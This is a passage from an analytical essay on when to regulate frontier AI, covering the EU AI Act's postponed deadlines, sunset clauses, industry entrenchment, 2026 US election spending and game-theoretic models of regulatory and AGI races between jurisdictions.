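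### Europe's postponed duties

The EU has already loosened part of its AI Act. Companies that sell AI systems for many "high-risk" uses originally had until 2 August 2026 to meet a long list of duties. An amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, and extended it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

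The Omnibus is good evidence that legislators can relax an AI law within two years of its entry into force, but weaker evidence that they can repeal one, because the duties remain law and the EU changed the dates before companies had to comply. The EU still began enforcing its separate duties for frontier models on 2 August.

A postponement also doesn't return the money companies have already spent on compliance. By late July, a careful company would already have paid for risk assessments, technical documentation and record-keeping, while one that had bet on a delay might have spent very little. If the duties eventually apply unchanged, the careful company will have done the work 16 months early, which at 10 per cent interest costs it about 14 per cent of what it spent. If the EU later drops or rewrites the duties, the company could lose much more. To estimate s from this episode, we would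 need to know what companies had spent by July and how much of that work they could still use.

The postponement also rewarded the companies that had not prepared, and others may copy them before the next deadline.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the advantage that existing law usually has, because nobody can block a lapse the way they can block a repeal. Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation* that when the first American Congress debated a tax on imports, some members thought a sunset unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal.

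The economists Dziuda and Loeper call sunset clauses the exception, while the legal scholar Gersen says an "overwhelming portion" of the laws that Congress enacts is temporary. They may be counting different things, since Congress votes on much of its spending every year, but pensions and public health insurance continue until it changes them.

In a draft paper, Dziuda and Loeper found that automatic sunsets improve welfare under mild conditions, because the current vote no longer determines the default for the next one. In the two-party example, the growth party could accept a one-year rule worth 3 to it this year, since it could still refuse to renew the rule next year. Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, which legislators know little about at first but will know more about by the renewal date.

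Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her case compelling for tax law but think she applies it too broadly. A frontier AI law with a sunset clause would also need tests, incident reports or some other source of new evidence, because a renewal date does not produce evidence by itself.

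Congress has let some laws with sunset clauses expire and renewed others. Its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expired after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. But Congress renewed most of the temporary provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001. These outcomes don't show whether Congress had learned which law was working.

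A sunset can do harm if the legislature fails to renew a rule that it still needs. The earlier rule with an s of 0.5 and a 60 per cent chance of repeal has an expected cost of 7.84 if adopted now. With a sunset and no risk of a failed renewal, the expected cost would be only 6.4, because the rule would always lapse if the technology proved safe. But if the technology is dangerous, or the legislature still doesn't know, a lapse exposes society to the later harm. Each percentage point of risk that renewal fails in those cases adds 0.286 to the expected cost. If that risk is above about 5 per cent, the permanent rule is better. A legislature that waits runs a similar risk, because adopting the rule later also requires a vote that could fail.

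That vote gives companies another chance to lobby for exemptions and legislators a chance to demand favours for keeping or ending the law. The industry may also have more influence by then. Alexander Hamilton, however, defended the American constitution's two-year limit on military funding by arguing that each vote would force legislators to reconsider the policy and let its opponents alert the public. For AI, that benefit would depend on whether the public paid as much attention to the renewal as the companies did.

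Sunsets also suit some duties better than others. Ending the testing rule for certain, instead of with a 60 per cent chance, saves an expected 1.44. Doing the same for the security rule saves only about 0.55, because most of the money has already been spent.

### Phase-ins and reviews

Companies that expect a rule to lapse may comply in the cheapest temporary way, for example by hiring contractors instead of building a secure facility. This raises s but may also reduce protection. If the testing rule prevented only half of the harm during the wait, its benefit would fall from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3.6 saved by waiting.

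A phase-in can cause the same problem. Starting with cheap duties and leaving expensive works until later gives the legislature time to cancel the works before companies have paid for them, but it postpones whatever protection the works would provide.

Fagan and Khan's own model explains why a distant deadline can discourage preparation. A crisis may arrive at any time, and people can prepare in ways that make a preventive law more effective. The later the law will take effect, the less they prepare, because the crisis may come first. If preparation did not depend on the date, lawmakers should act when the hazard rate reaches

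rK / (B − K)

where r is the interest rate, K is the cost of the law and B is the present value of what it would save in a crisis. With an r of 0.04, a K of 10 and a B of 50, that is 1 per cent a year. Because an earlier date also encourages people to prepare, the best date is earlier than this formula implies. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same outcome. AI companies may not, so a late deadline could weaken their preparation even more.

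A review clause requires the legislature or an agency to reconsider a law but leaves the law in force meanwhile. This avoids an accidental lapse, but a review that ends in gridlock changes nothing. To address this, Wansley proposes that an agency commit in advance to adopting a stricter rule once a private party credibly shows that the benefits justify the cost. A company with a cheaper safety method would then have a reason to develop it and prove that it works.

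Lawmakers can also make a law adaptable by writing it less precisely. In *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, Deffains and Obidzinski treat imprecision as a form of flexibility and conclude that the less precise a law is, the sooner lawmakers should enact it. A duty to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic misuse can cover new dangers without an amendment, while a list of required tests may soon be out of date. But under a duty this broad, companies don't know how much precaution is enough.

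Flexibility can also discourage investment if companies fear that the government will change the rules after they have spent their money. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* (Anderlini and colleagues) finds that rigid law is better early in a technology's development, when this problem is severe, and that flexible law is better in the middle stages. A compromise for AI would be to fix the review dates and the grounds for change in advance, while letting regulators update the technical requirements.

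Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend treating AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be nearly existential, and should revisit their decisions as evidence arrives. That advice works only if a later legislature can still tighten or loosen the rules. Once a rule lapses, companies may release models or build products that a new rule could not easily withdraw. According to an article from Bocconi University, businesses sometimes make reversal harder on purpose, for instance by integrating platforms after a merger so that regulators can't easily separate them.

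## Does industry become harder to regulate while government waits?

In the worked example, a legislature that waits can always adopt the rule a year later, at the same cost of 10. Pindyck's model similarly assumes that the right to regulate never expires and that the cost K never rises. Both assumptions may be false for a growing industry. Companies build products around a technology, customers come to depend on it, and the technology's owners have more money to spend on politics. This process, called entrenchment, can make a later rule more expensive or prevent it from passing.

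### Control that costs more later

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. One of his examples was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could predict the air pollution they would cause.

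*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economy and society. The deployment that reveals a harm therefore also makes the harm harder to control, which is a further disadvantage of learning by doing.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reports that he advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer those with low fixed costs, so that mistakes would be cheap to correct. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. The data centres that train frontier models have at least the last three of these features.

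He also described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners build power stations because they forecast growing demand, consumers use the extra power, and the forecast seems correct. Data centres could have the same effect if companies build them for expected demand and then sell the computing power cheaply enough to create that demand.

The worked example shows how much a rising price matters. With a reporting duty in place, waiting costs 8.3. This includes 2.8 for the later rule, because the legislature adopts it in only 28 per cent of cases. If the rule's cost rises to K₂ during the wait, waiting costs

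5.5 + 0.28K₂

This exceeds 10, the cost of adopting the rule now, only if K₂ is above about 16. The cost would have to rise by about 60 per cent in a year, so rising cost alone is a fairly weak reason to adopt the rule now.

### Lock-in through increasing returns

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two such technologies competing for customers with different tastes. Each customer chooses whichever is better for them at the time and keeps it.

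Suppose that half of all customers prefer an AI system that is easy to audit and half prefer a faster one. Each system is worth 2 more to the customers who prefer it, and each sale of a system makes it worth 0.1 more to later customers. Once either system leads by more than 20 customers, all later customers choose it. If the fast system leads by 30, a subsidy of just over 1 for the auditable system would win back the customers who prefer it. If the lead is 100, the subsidy must exceed 8 to win back any of them.

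Arthur concludes that with increasing returns the timing of policy becomes "all-important", because a small push works only before one technology is too far ahead. His best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop typewriters from jamming, typists learned the layout, and it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people prefer a technology they think others will choose.

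Lock-in isn't inevitable even in his model, because two technologies can share the market if their improvements level off. Lock-in also affects some AI rules more than others. A duty to test models applies to every supplier and doesn't require customers to switch, so it may cost little more after lock-in than before. A rule requiring a different design could become much more expensive, because customers would have to rebuild whatever they had connected to the old design.

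### How companies come to defend a policy

*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris 1995; journal version 1999) argues that policies last because, once a policy exists, companies make investments that suit it and then have more to lose if it ends. A common explanation is that the people who benefit from a policy lobby to keep it. Coate and Morris consider this incomplete, because a group powerful enough to keep a policy should have been powerful enough to obtain it in the first place.

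In an invented case that fits the model, a company earns 10 a year in its ordinary business. In a second business it would earn 16 a year with a favourable policy and 5 without it. Switching between the two businesses costs the company 2 each time. The policy costs citizens 20 each year the company uses it. Next year's politician cares about society's total wealth but will give up 2 units of it for each unit of political contributions.

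1. The government adopts the policy this year. The company moves into the favoured business because it expects to earn 24 over two years, after moving costs and contributions, compared with 20 if it stays put.
2. Next year, the company has already paid to move. It will earn 16 if the policy continues, or 8 if the policy ends and it has to pay to move back. Keeping the policy is therefore worth 8 to the company.
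3. Keeping the policy makes society 12 poorer, so the politician wants contributions of at least 6.
4. The company pays the 6, and the policy continues.

If the government had not adopted the policy this year, the company would have stayed in its ordinary business. The policy would then be worth only 4 to the company next year, because the company would still have to pay to move. The politician would want 8 because society would lose 16, so there would be no deal. The company would be willing to pay 4 less than if the policy had been adopted this year, a difference of twice the moving cost.

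For AI, the favourable policy could be the absence of a safety rule. Companies that have designed products and signed contracts expecting to release AI models without outside tests would pay more to prevent a testing law than they would have before making those commitments. The model implies that the effect grows with sunk investment and disappears if companies can adapt for free.

The result also depends on who else takes part in politics. Coate and Morris assume that only the company lobbies, because each citizen loses too little to organise. If citizens did organise, they could outbid the company. With several companies, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the policy may then lapse. Voters might also elect a politician who is less interested in contributions.

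Fear that a good temporary policy will persist can stop a government from adopting it. Suppose the policy in the example also brought citizens a benefit of 21, in its first year only. One year would leave citizens better off by 1 and the company by 2. Two years would leave citizens worse off by 19, so voters who expect the policy to persist will want the government to refuse it. The same fear could stop a government from granting a temporary exemption to a young AI industry.

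### When the later rule is blocked

Let e be the chance that a later rule is blocked, whether by industry opposition or by something else. With the reporting duty, the chance of learning the truth, q, is 0.9. A block matters only if the legislature would have adopted the rule, which happens in two cases:

- With probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, it learns that the technology is dangerous. The expected later harm is then 0.3 × 500 = 150. A block saves the rule's cost of 10 but leaves society exposed to the harm, for a net loss of 140.
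- With probability 0.1, it learns nothing. The expected later harm is 30, so a block causes a net loss of 20.

Together, these add

0.18 × 140 + 0.1 × 20 = 27.2

for a block that is certain, so waiting costs 8.3 + 27.2e. Adopting the rule now costs 10 and is better once e is above 6.25 per cent. Better information raises this limit only slightly. Even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth and the reporting duty were free, the legislature should act now if e were above 10.7 per cent.

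The chance of harm after the wait, b, had no effect on the decision before, but it matters once a late rule may never pass:

| Chance of harm after the wait, if dangerous (b) | Adopt the rule now if e is above |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13.9 per cent |
| 0.3 | 6.25 per cent |
| 0.6 | 3 per cent |

The answer is the same if today's vote, like next year's, might fail, because after a failed vote the legislature would be where it would have been had it waited, and it could try again. The argument therefore doesn't require e to grow. A constant 10 per cent risk of failure is enough, because a legislature that starts now gets two attempts instead of one. The argument doesn't hold if a failed attempt makes the next one harder, for instance by prompting companies to organise.

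However, the example allows only one later attempt. If a legislature could try every year, e would be lower, because it would be the chance that every attempt failed before the harm occurred.

A late rule can also pass but prevent less harm, because lobbyists may have weakened it or developers may have released model weights that nobody can recall. Each percentage point of the later harm that the rule fails to prevent adds 0.3 to the loss from waiting. If it fails to prevent more than about 6 per cent, acting now is better, provided that an early rule would have prevented that harm.

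Winter and Bullock recommend giving regulators flexible powers in advance, as well as expertise. Suppose e is 20 per cent for a new law but only 5 per cent for an agency that already has the power to issue the rule. Waiting costs 13.7 in the first case and 9.7 in the second, so granting the power in advance could make waiting the better choice. Hiring experts alone would shorten delays but wouldn't overcome opposition in the legislature.

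### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulation in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Coate and Morris's assumption that only one side lobbies doesn't hold here.

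Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its report, with two races undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

The most direct contest was the June primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. His defeat might deter other legislators from writing such laws. It also mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

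Political spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

The industry's growth also created opponents. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio, which both have many new ones. But Republicans lost ground across the country, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to these defeats.

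An unpopular industry may still be able to block a law. A federal bill must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If the House, the Senate and the president each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a rule, e would be 27 per cent, far above the limit in the worked example. However, this obstacle existed before the AI industry grew, and one election can't show whether e is rising.

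### Early rules can entrench companies too

An early rule may protect companies that are already large. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 25 per cent for one earning $20 million. Some smaller companies will never enter the market, and the companies in it will face less competition. California and New York reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers.

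Coate and Morris's mechanism can also make a rule hard to repeal. A large company that has paid for a compliance department may want to keep the rule because new rivals must pay for one too. It might then lobby against repeal even if the technology proves safe. Winter and Bullock warn that acting too early can lock in badly designed rules, and such rules could last partly because companies have adapted to them.

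Suppose lost competition adds 2 to the cost of the rule, no matter when the legislature adopts it. Adopting now costs 12, while waiting costs about 8.9 + 26.6e. The legislature should act now only if e is above about 12 per cent, almost twice the earlier threshold.

In the worked example, a blocked repeal adds less to expected cost than a blocked rule does. If companies could recover half of the 10 they spend, certainty that repeal would be blocked would add 3.6 to the expected cost of acting early, compared with 27.2 for certainty that a later rule would be blocked. The difference is large because the possible harm is much greater than the cost of the rule. For a minor danger, getting stuck with an unnecessary rule could be a greater risk than being unable to pass one later.

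### When waiting makes a rule easier to pass

Incidents can overcome opposition to regulation. The Medicare breach, for example, led the Australian government to promise stricter reporting rules. In the United States, NDTV Profit reports that concern about AI grew in 2026 amid a series of AI-enabled hacks.

A single value of e hides this effect, because a rule may be hard to pass without news but easy to pass after evidence of danger. Suppose that the chance of a block is 50 per cent if the legislature learns nothing and 2 per cent if it learns that the technology is dangerous. Waiting then costs

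8.3 + 25.2 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.5 = 9.8

which is still slightly less than adopting the rule now. What matters most is whether a legislature with good evidence of danger could act on it. Scandals and accidents may help, but private test results might not persuade anyone who has a reason to doubt them.

Some developers also want binding rules. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework, and Anthropic has paid for campaigns for stricter regulation. A careful company may want a law to stop less careful rivals from undercutting it, but it may also want one that its rivals would find harder to afford. Either motive lowers e, although the second could produce a worse rule. A company may also support a light federal law to override stricter state laws.

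California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers despite the industry's growth, and voters have since elected Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, architects of AI laws in California and Colorado, to Congress. This is good evidence that the industry cannot yet block every rule. It is weaker evidence that legislatures could pass rules that are expensive to follow, because the new laws mostly require companies to publish, report and follow their own plans.

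### How to measure e

The best starting point would be a record of AI bills in every state, showing how strict each was when introduced, how it changed, whether it passed and how long it took. Researchers could then compare similar bills over several years, and between states where AI investment grew quickly and states where it did not. If entrenchment is raising e, strict bills should fail or lose provisions more often where investment grew most. Comparing votes before and after major incidents would show how far bad news lowers e.

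Counting bills alone would underestimate e, because legislators may not introduce a bill they expect to fail. Early drafts and interviews with legislators could reveal some of these missing bills. Lobbying spending is also hard to interpret, because companies may spend most where a strict rule is likely to pass, which would make lobbying appear to help regulation. Lobbying records that name the bill and the company's position would be more useful than spending totals, especially if they showed companies changing position after large investments.

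Even good records might not show whether e is above or below 6 per cent. If 20 comparable bills all passed, an e of 14 per cent would still be just plausible by the usual statistical standard. Ruling out an e above 6.25 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 47 successes in a row. A few failures among those 20 bills would be much more informative, because they would suggest e is well above the limit.

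## What changes when several jurisdictions choose their timing?

The legislature in the worked example decides alone, but a real government may learn from a neighbour's law, lose companies to that neighbour, or find that its own companies already follow the neighbour's rules. Each government's best date to regulate then depends on the dates the others choose. A real-options model with this feature is called an option game, and economists first developed such games to study rival companies.

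### How a rival can erase the value of waiting

Suppose a company can build a plant for 100. The plant would be worth 120 today, and its value moves randomly like the harm θ in Pindyck's model, with the same exponent γ of 2. A company without rivals should therefore wait until the value reaches 200, twice the cost.

Now suppose that two companies can build a plant and the market has room for only one. This is a preemption game, in which the company that moves first is the leader and the other is the follower, who here gets nothing. If one plans to build when the plant is worth 200, the other does better by building at 199, which gives the first a reason to build at 198. This undercutting stops only at 100, where the plant is worth no more than it costs. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) explains that the fear of being second removes the value of waiting,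 and ordinary cost-benefit analysis becomes the right guide again.

In *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999), Huisman and Kort find that a company may even do best by investing at a loss. A project that loses 5 is worth undertaking if letting a rival go first would cost 15. In *Real Options and Strategic Competition* (2004), Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre describe a similar result from Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of two landlords with ageing buildings, where a new building lowers the rent on the old one next door. Over a range of demand both landlords hold back, but if demand falls far enough, each fears that the other will build first, and both build at the same time. This could explain construction booms in falling markets.

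Rivalry can also lengthen the wait. In Weeds's model, two companies compete for a patent, and the first to start research doesn't always win. Both may wait longer than a single company would, because starting would prompt the rival to start too.

If the follower can learn from the leader's results, there may be a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to go first. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) shows that such a game produces preemption if the leader gains more from its head start than the follower gains from the information, and attrition otherwise.

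### Harm that crosses borders

Governments have a reason to delay even if they learn nothing from each other. Suppose two identical countries split Pindyck's pollution example, so that each emits half the pollution, suffers half the harm, and can end its own emissions for $1 billion. Each country pays the full cost of its rule but gets only half the benefit, so it waits until harm reaches $64 a ton instead of the $32 in the original example. If ten countries split the example, each would wait until harm reached $320 a ton.

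Waiting for $64 is the correct timing for each country deciding separately, but it is too late for the two together. Their rules have a combined value today of $0.59 billion if both wait for $64, compared with $0.78 billion if they agree to act at $32.

Climate policy is hard to explain by free-riding alone. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together over time. He argues that one country's efforts help others learn whether a green transition works and pays. Cheaper solar panels could also have led many countries to act at once.

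### Learning from a neighbour's law

The reporting duty in the worked example costs 0.5 and raises the chance of learning the truth from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose that two jurisdictions face the same danger and that both learn from reports made to either one. If neither enacts the duty, each immediately adopts the full rule, which costs 10. The table gives the cost to one jurisdiction.

| | The other enacts the duty | The other does not |
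|---|---|---|
| Enact the duty | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Do not enact it | 7.8 | 10 |

Each jurisdiction would like the other to go first, but would rather enact the reporting duty itself than have no reports at all. The game has two stable outcomes, each with only one jurisdiction enacting the duty, and nothing in the game determines which outcome will occur.

If they can't coordinate, each may behave unpredictably. In the mixed equilibrium, each enacts the duty with a probability x that leaves the other indifferent:

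8.3 = 7.8x + 10(1 − x)

This gives x ≈ 0.77. Both jurisdictions enact the duty 60 per cent of the time, exactly one does 35 per cent of the time, and neither does 5 per cent of the time. Each bears an average cost of 8.3, the same as if it always enacted the duty, so neither gains on average from the chance to free-ride.

Adding jurisdictions raises the chance that nobody enacts the duty, because each counts on the others to do it. That chance is 19 per cent with ten jurisdictions and 22 per cent with fifty.

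Jurisdictions are less tempted to rely on a neighbour's reports if those reports are less useful than domestic ones. If a neighbour's reports raised the chance of learning only to 0.8, relying on them would cost 8.6, and each jurisdiction would enact its own duty whatever the other did. California and New York keep incident reports confidential, which probably makes them less useful elsewhere. But when each jurisdiction enacts its own duty, several governments pay for much the same information.

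In Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, districts choose both whether to try a policy and which one to try. Each chooses a policy that suits its neighbours poorly, to discourage them from free-riding, even though the districts would learn most from each other by trying similar policies. A central government that will later impose a single policy can improve on this, because the districts then compete to have theirs chosen.

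A policy can spread even when governments don't learn from one another. For example, if ten states each tried a rule independently and kept it only if it worked, a good rule would spread among them. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compare governments that learn only from their own experience with governments that also learn from others. The results are so similar that much of the accepted evidence for learning between governments could have arisen without it.

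### Losing an industry or setting the standard

A government may also wait because it fears companies will leave. In the worked example without a reporting duty, adopting the rule costs 10 and waiting costs 11. Suppose a jurisdiction that regulates alone loses business worth 3 to the other.

| | The other adopts the rule | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | 10 | 13 |
| Wait | 8 | 11 |

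Each jurisdiction does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and each bears a loss of 11, although each would bear only 10 if they adopted the rule together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need enforcement because each side would gain by breaking it. If the lost business disappeared instead of moving, a jurisdiction that waited while the other regulated would still bear a loss of 11, so each would adopt the rule if it trusted the other to do the same. Agreeing on a common starting date might then be enough.

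How many companies would leave a jurisdiction depends on what triggers its rule. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it has its offices. A company therefore can't avoid the law by moving abroad, though it can release its model late in Europe or not at all.

If the market is too valuable to give up, the rule may change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company that must meet a strict European standard may find it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere. The effect seems most likely for tests of a frontier model itself, since a company trains the model once and sells it around the world. It is less likely for rules about particular uses, because a company can switch off a feature in one region.

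Under the Brussels effect, companies already comply with the first jurisdiction's rule, so a second rule costs less but prevents little extra harm. The effect also gives governments a reason to go first, since they can write the standard that others copy. In the reporting game, a jurisdiction would rather lead than follow if writing that standard were worth more than 0.5 to it. A much higher value would create a preemption game, in which regulators rush out rules before they know what to require.

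### A catastrophe that cancels out

The fear of falling behind is greatest when the prize is the technology itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it is safe. The follower receives a share S of the value. If the system is unsafe, each country suffers a harm of D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

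- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

which doesn't contain D. Deploying is worth more than nothing to the leader only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Between these two values, each country would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this the "suicide region". The thresholds imply that it exists whenever (1 − π)D is greater than SI/(1 − 2S). Tan's proof gives a different condition, which doesn't follow from the thresholds, but the conclusion stands. If the winner takes everything, any risk of catastrophe is enough for the region to exist.

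Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything.

| Value of AGI above which | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| The two countries together expect to gain | 62.5 | 512.5 |

If V is 30 and D is 100, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −20, so each country wants to lead. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the first threshold doesn't change, but the suicide region becomes ten times wider.

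In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so greater destruction makes an attack less attractive. Tan also argues that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise both countries' estimates of D.

Such a warning could speed up the race if each country thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a country puts its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 per cent. With a D of 100, leading reduces its expected harm by 5, so it will deploy once V exceeds 6.25 instead of 12.5. With a D of 1,000, it would deploy even if V were zero, to keep the rival from going first.

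The same cancellation applies to regulation. A government that expects a foreign developer to create the same danger anyway has little reason to regulate early, however large the danger is.

However, Tan compares leading only with following, so at least one country always deploys. If neither deployed at a V of 30, each would get 0 rather than −6, so a country that trusted its rival to hold back for good would hold back too. Countries deploy in this model because each expects its rival to do so eventually, and it is better to deploy just before the rival than just after.

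### Liability and shared prizes

Tan proposes restoring the missing deterrent by making the leader alone pay a penalty if its system is unsafe. The threshold for leading then becomes, in a winner-takes-all race,

[I + (1 − π) × penalty] / π

A penalty of 2D makes the leader count the harm to both countries, which raises the threshold to the level that is best for the two together. In the example, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan states that closing the suicide region takes 2D, but D is enough. In the example, a penalty of D raises the threshold to 37.5, where the leader no longer expects a loss, leaving the penalty aside.

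Nobody could collect such a penalty after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore suggests that developers should post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. A developer that deployed without a certificate would then lose the money for certain instead of with a probability of 20 per cent, so a deposit of 40 would deter it as much as a penalty of 200 would.

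Tan accepts that no company or country could post a large enough deposit to cover global ruin, and recommends liability mainly for severe disasters that people would survive. The scheme is also politically difficult because the players in the model are sovereign states, and no regulator has the authority to hold deposits from the United States and China. A national government could still impose the scheme on its own developers.

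The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, a treaty that gave the follower 40 per cent of the value would raise the threshold to 62.5. If D were 1,000, the share would have to be almost 49 per cent. A country that expected AGI to bring military dominance might not believe a promise to share it.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W measures the winner's advantage. Each country loses C in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15 per cent if it raced, a figure based loosely on surveys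 of AI researchers.

Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15/σ and σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. With a σ of 0.1, a country that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. For two equally capable countries, it is better to pause:

- if the rival also pauses, when C is above W(1 − e^(−B))/0.3 − 1
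- even if the rival races, when C is above 0.85W(e^B − 1)/0.3 − 1

The table gives these thresholds for the three cases Roussel and colleagues plot. C measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of winning safely, so a C of 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
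| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, both countries race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will do what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

Unequal countries may choose differently. In the top row's case, a country with a lead of 0.3 on the model's scale would win 95 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses however small C is, while the other country races unless C is above 3.9, using the leader's pause to catch up.

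The size of the catastrophe matters in this model because a pause makes a catastrophe less likely. If both countries race, the chance is 15 per cent. If one of two equals pauses alone, the chance falls to about 12 per cent, since the country that pauses may still win. If both pause, it falls to zero. As σ approaches zero, a country that pauses alone has no chance of winning and no effect on the danger, so no value of C justifies pausing alone, which is Tan's result. But a joint pause remains stable when C is above about 2.3, because it still removes the danger. Tan's comparison leaves out that option.

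The two papers therefore make different assumptions about what happens when a country holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. In the other model, the rival may stop as well, and a careful country may still win. Tan's assumption seems better suited to the last weeks of a close race, and the other to the years before it. In a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, cooperation can also be stable before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

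Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all danger, which makes restraint look easier than it would be. They also treat the race as a single decision. They acknowledge that a longer game could change the result, since a country might pause only until its rival came close.

They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. As evidence, they cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. These steps show concern, but they involved little sacrifice, and none required a country to give up a lead.

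OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for rivals, which a pure version of Tan's race model would not predict. They probably paused because the incidents behind the decisions threatened their own reputations and finances, and a private cost doesn't cancel out. This gives some support to Tan's case for liability.

### Who has waited for whom?

If free-riding were the main force, most governments would have waited for someone else to regulate AI. Several did not.

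| Jurisdiction | Main steps |
|---|---|
| China | Binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023 |
| European Union | AI Act in 2024, duties for frontier models since August 2025 |
| South Korea | General AI law in force since January 2026 |
| Japan | Law to promote AI in 2025, without penalties |
| United Kingdom | Safety institute since November 2023, no law for frontier developers |
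| United States (federal) | Order to share safety test results in 2023, revoked in January 2025; voluntary accord in September 2026 |
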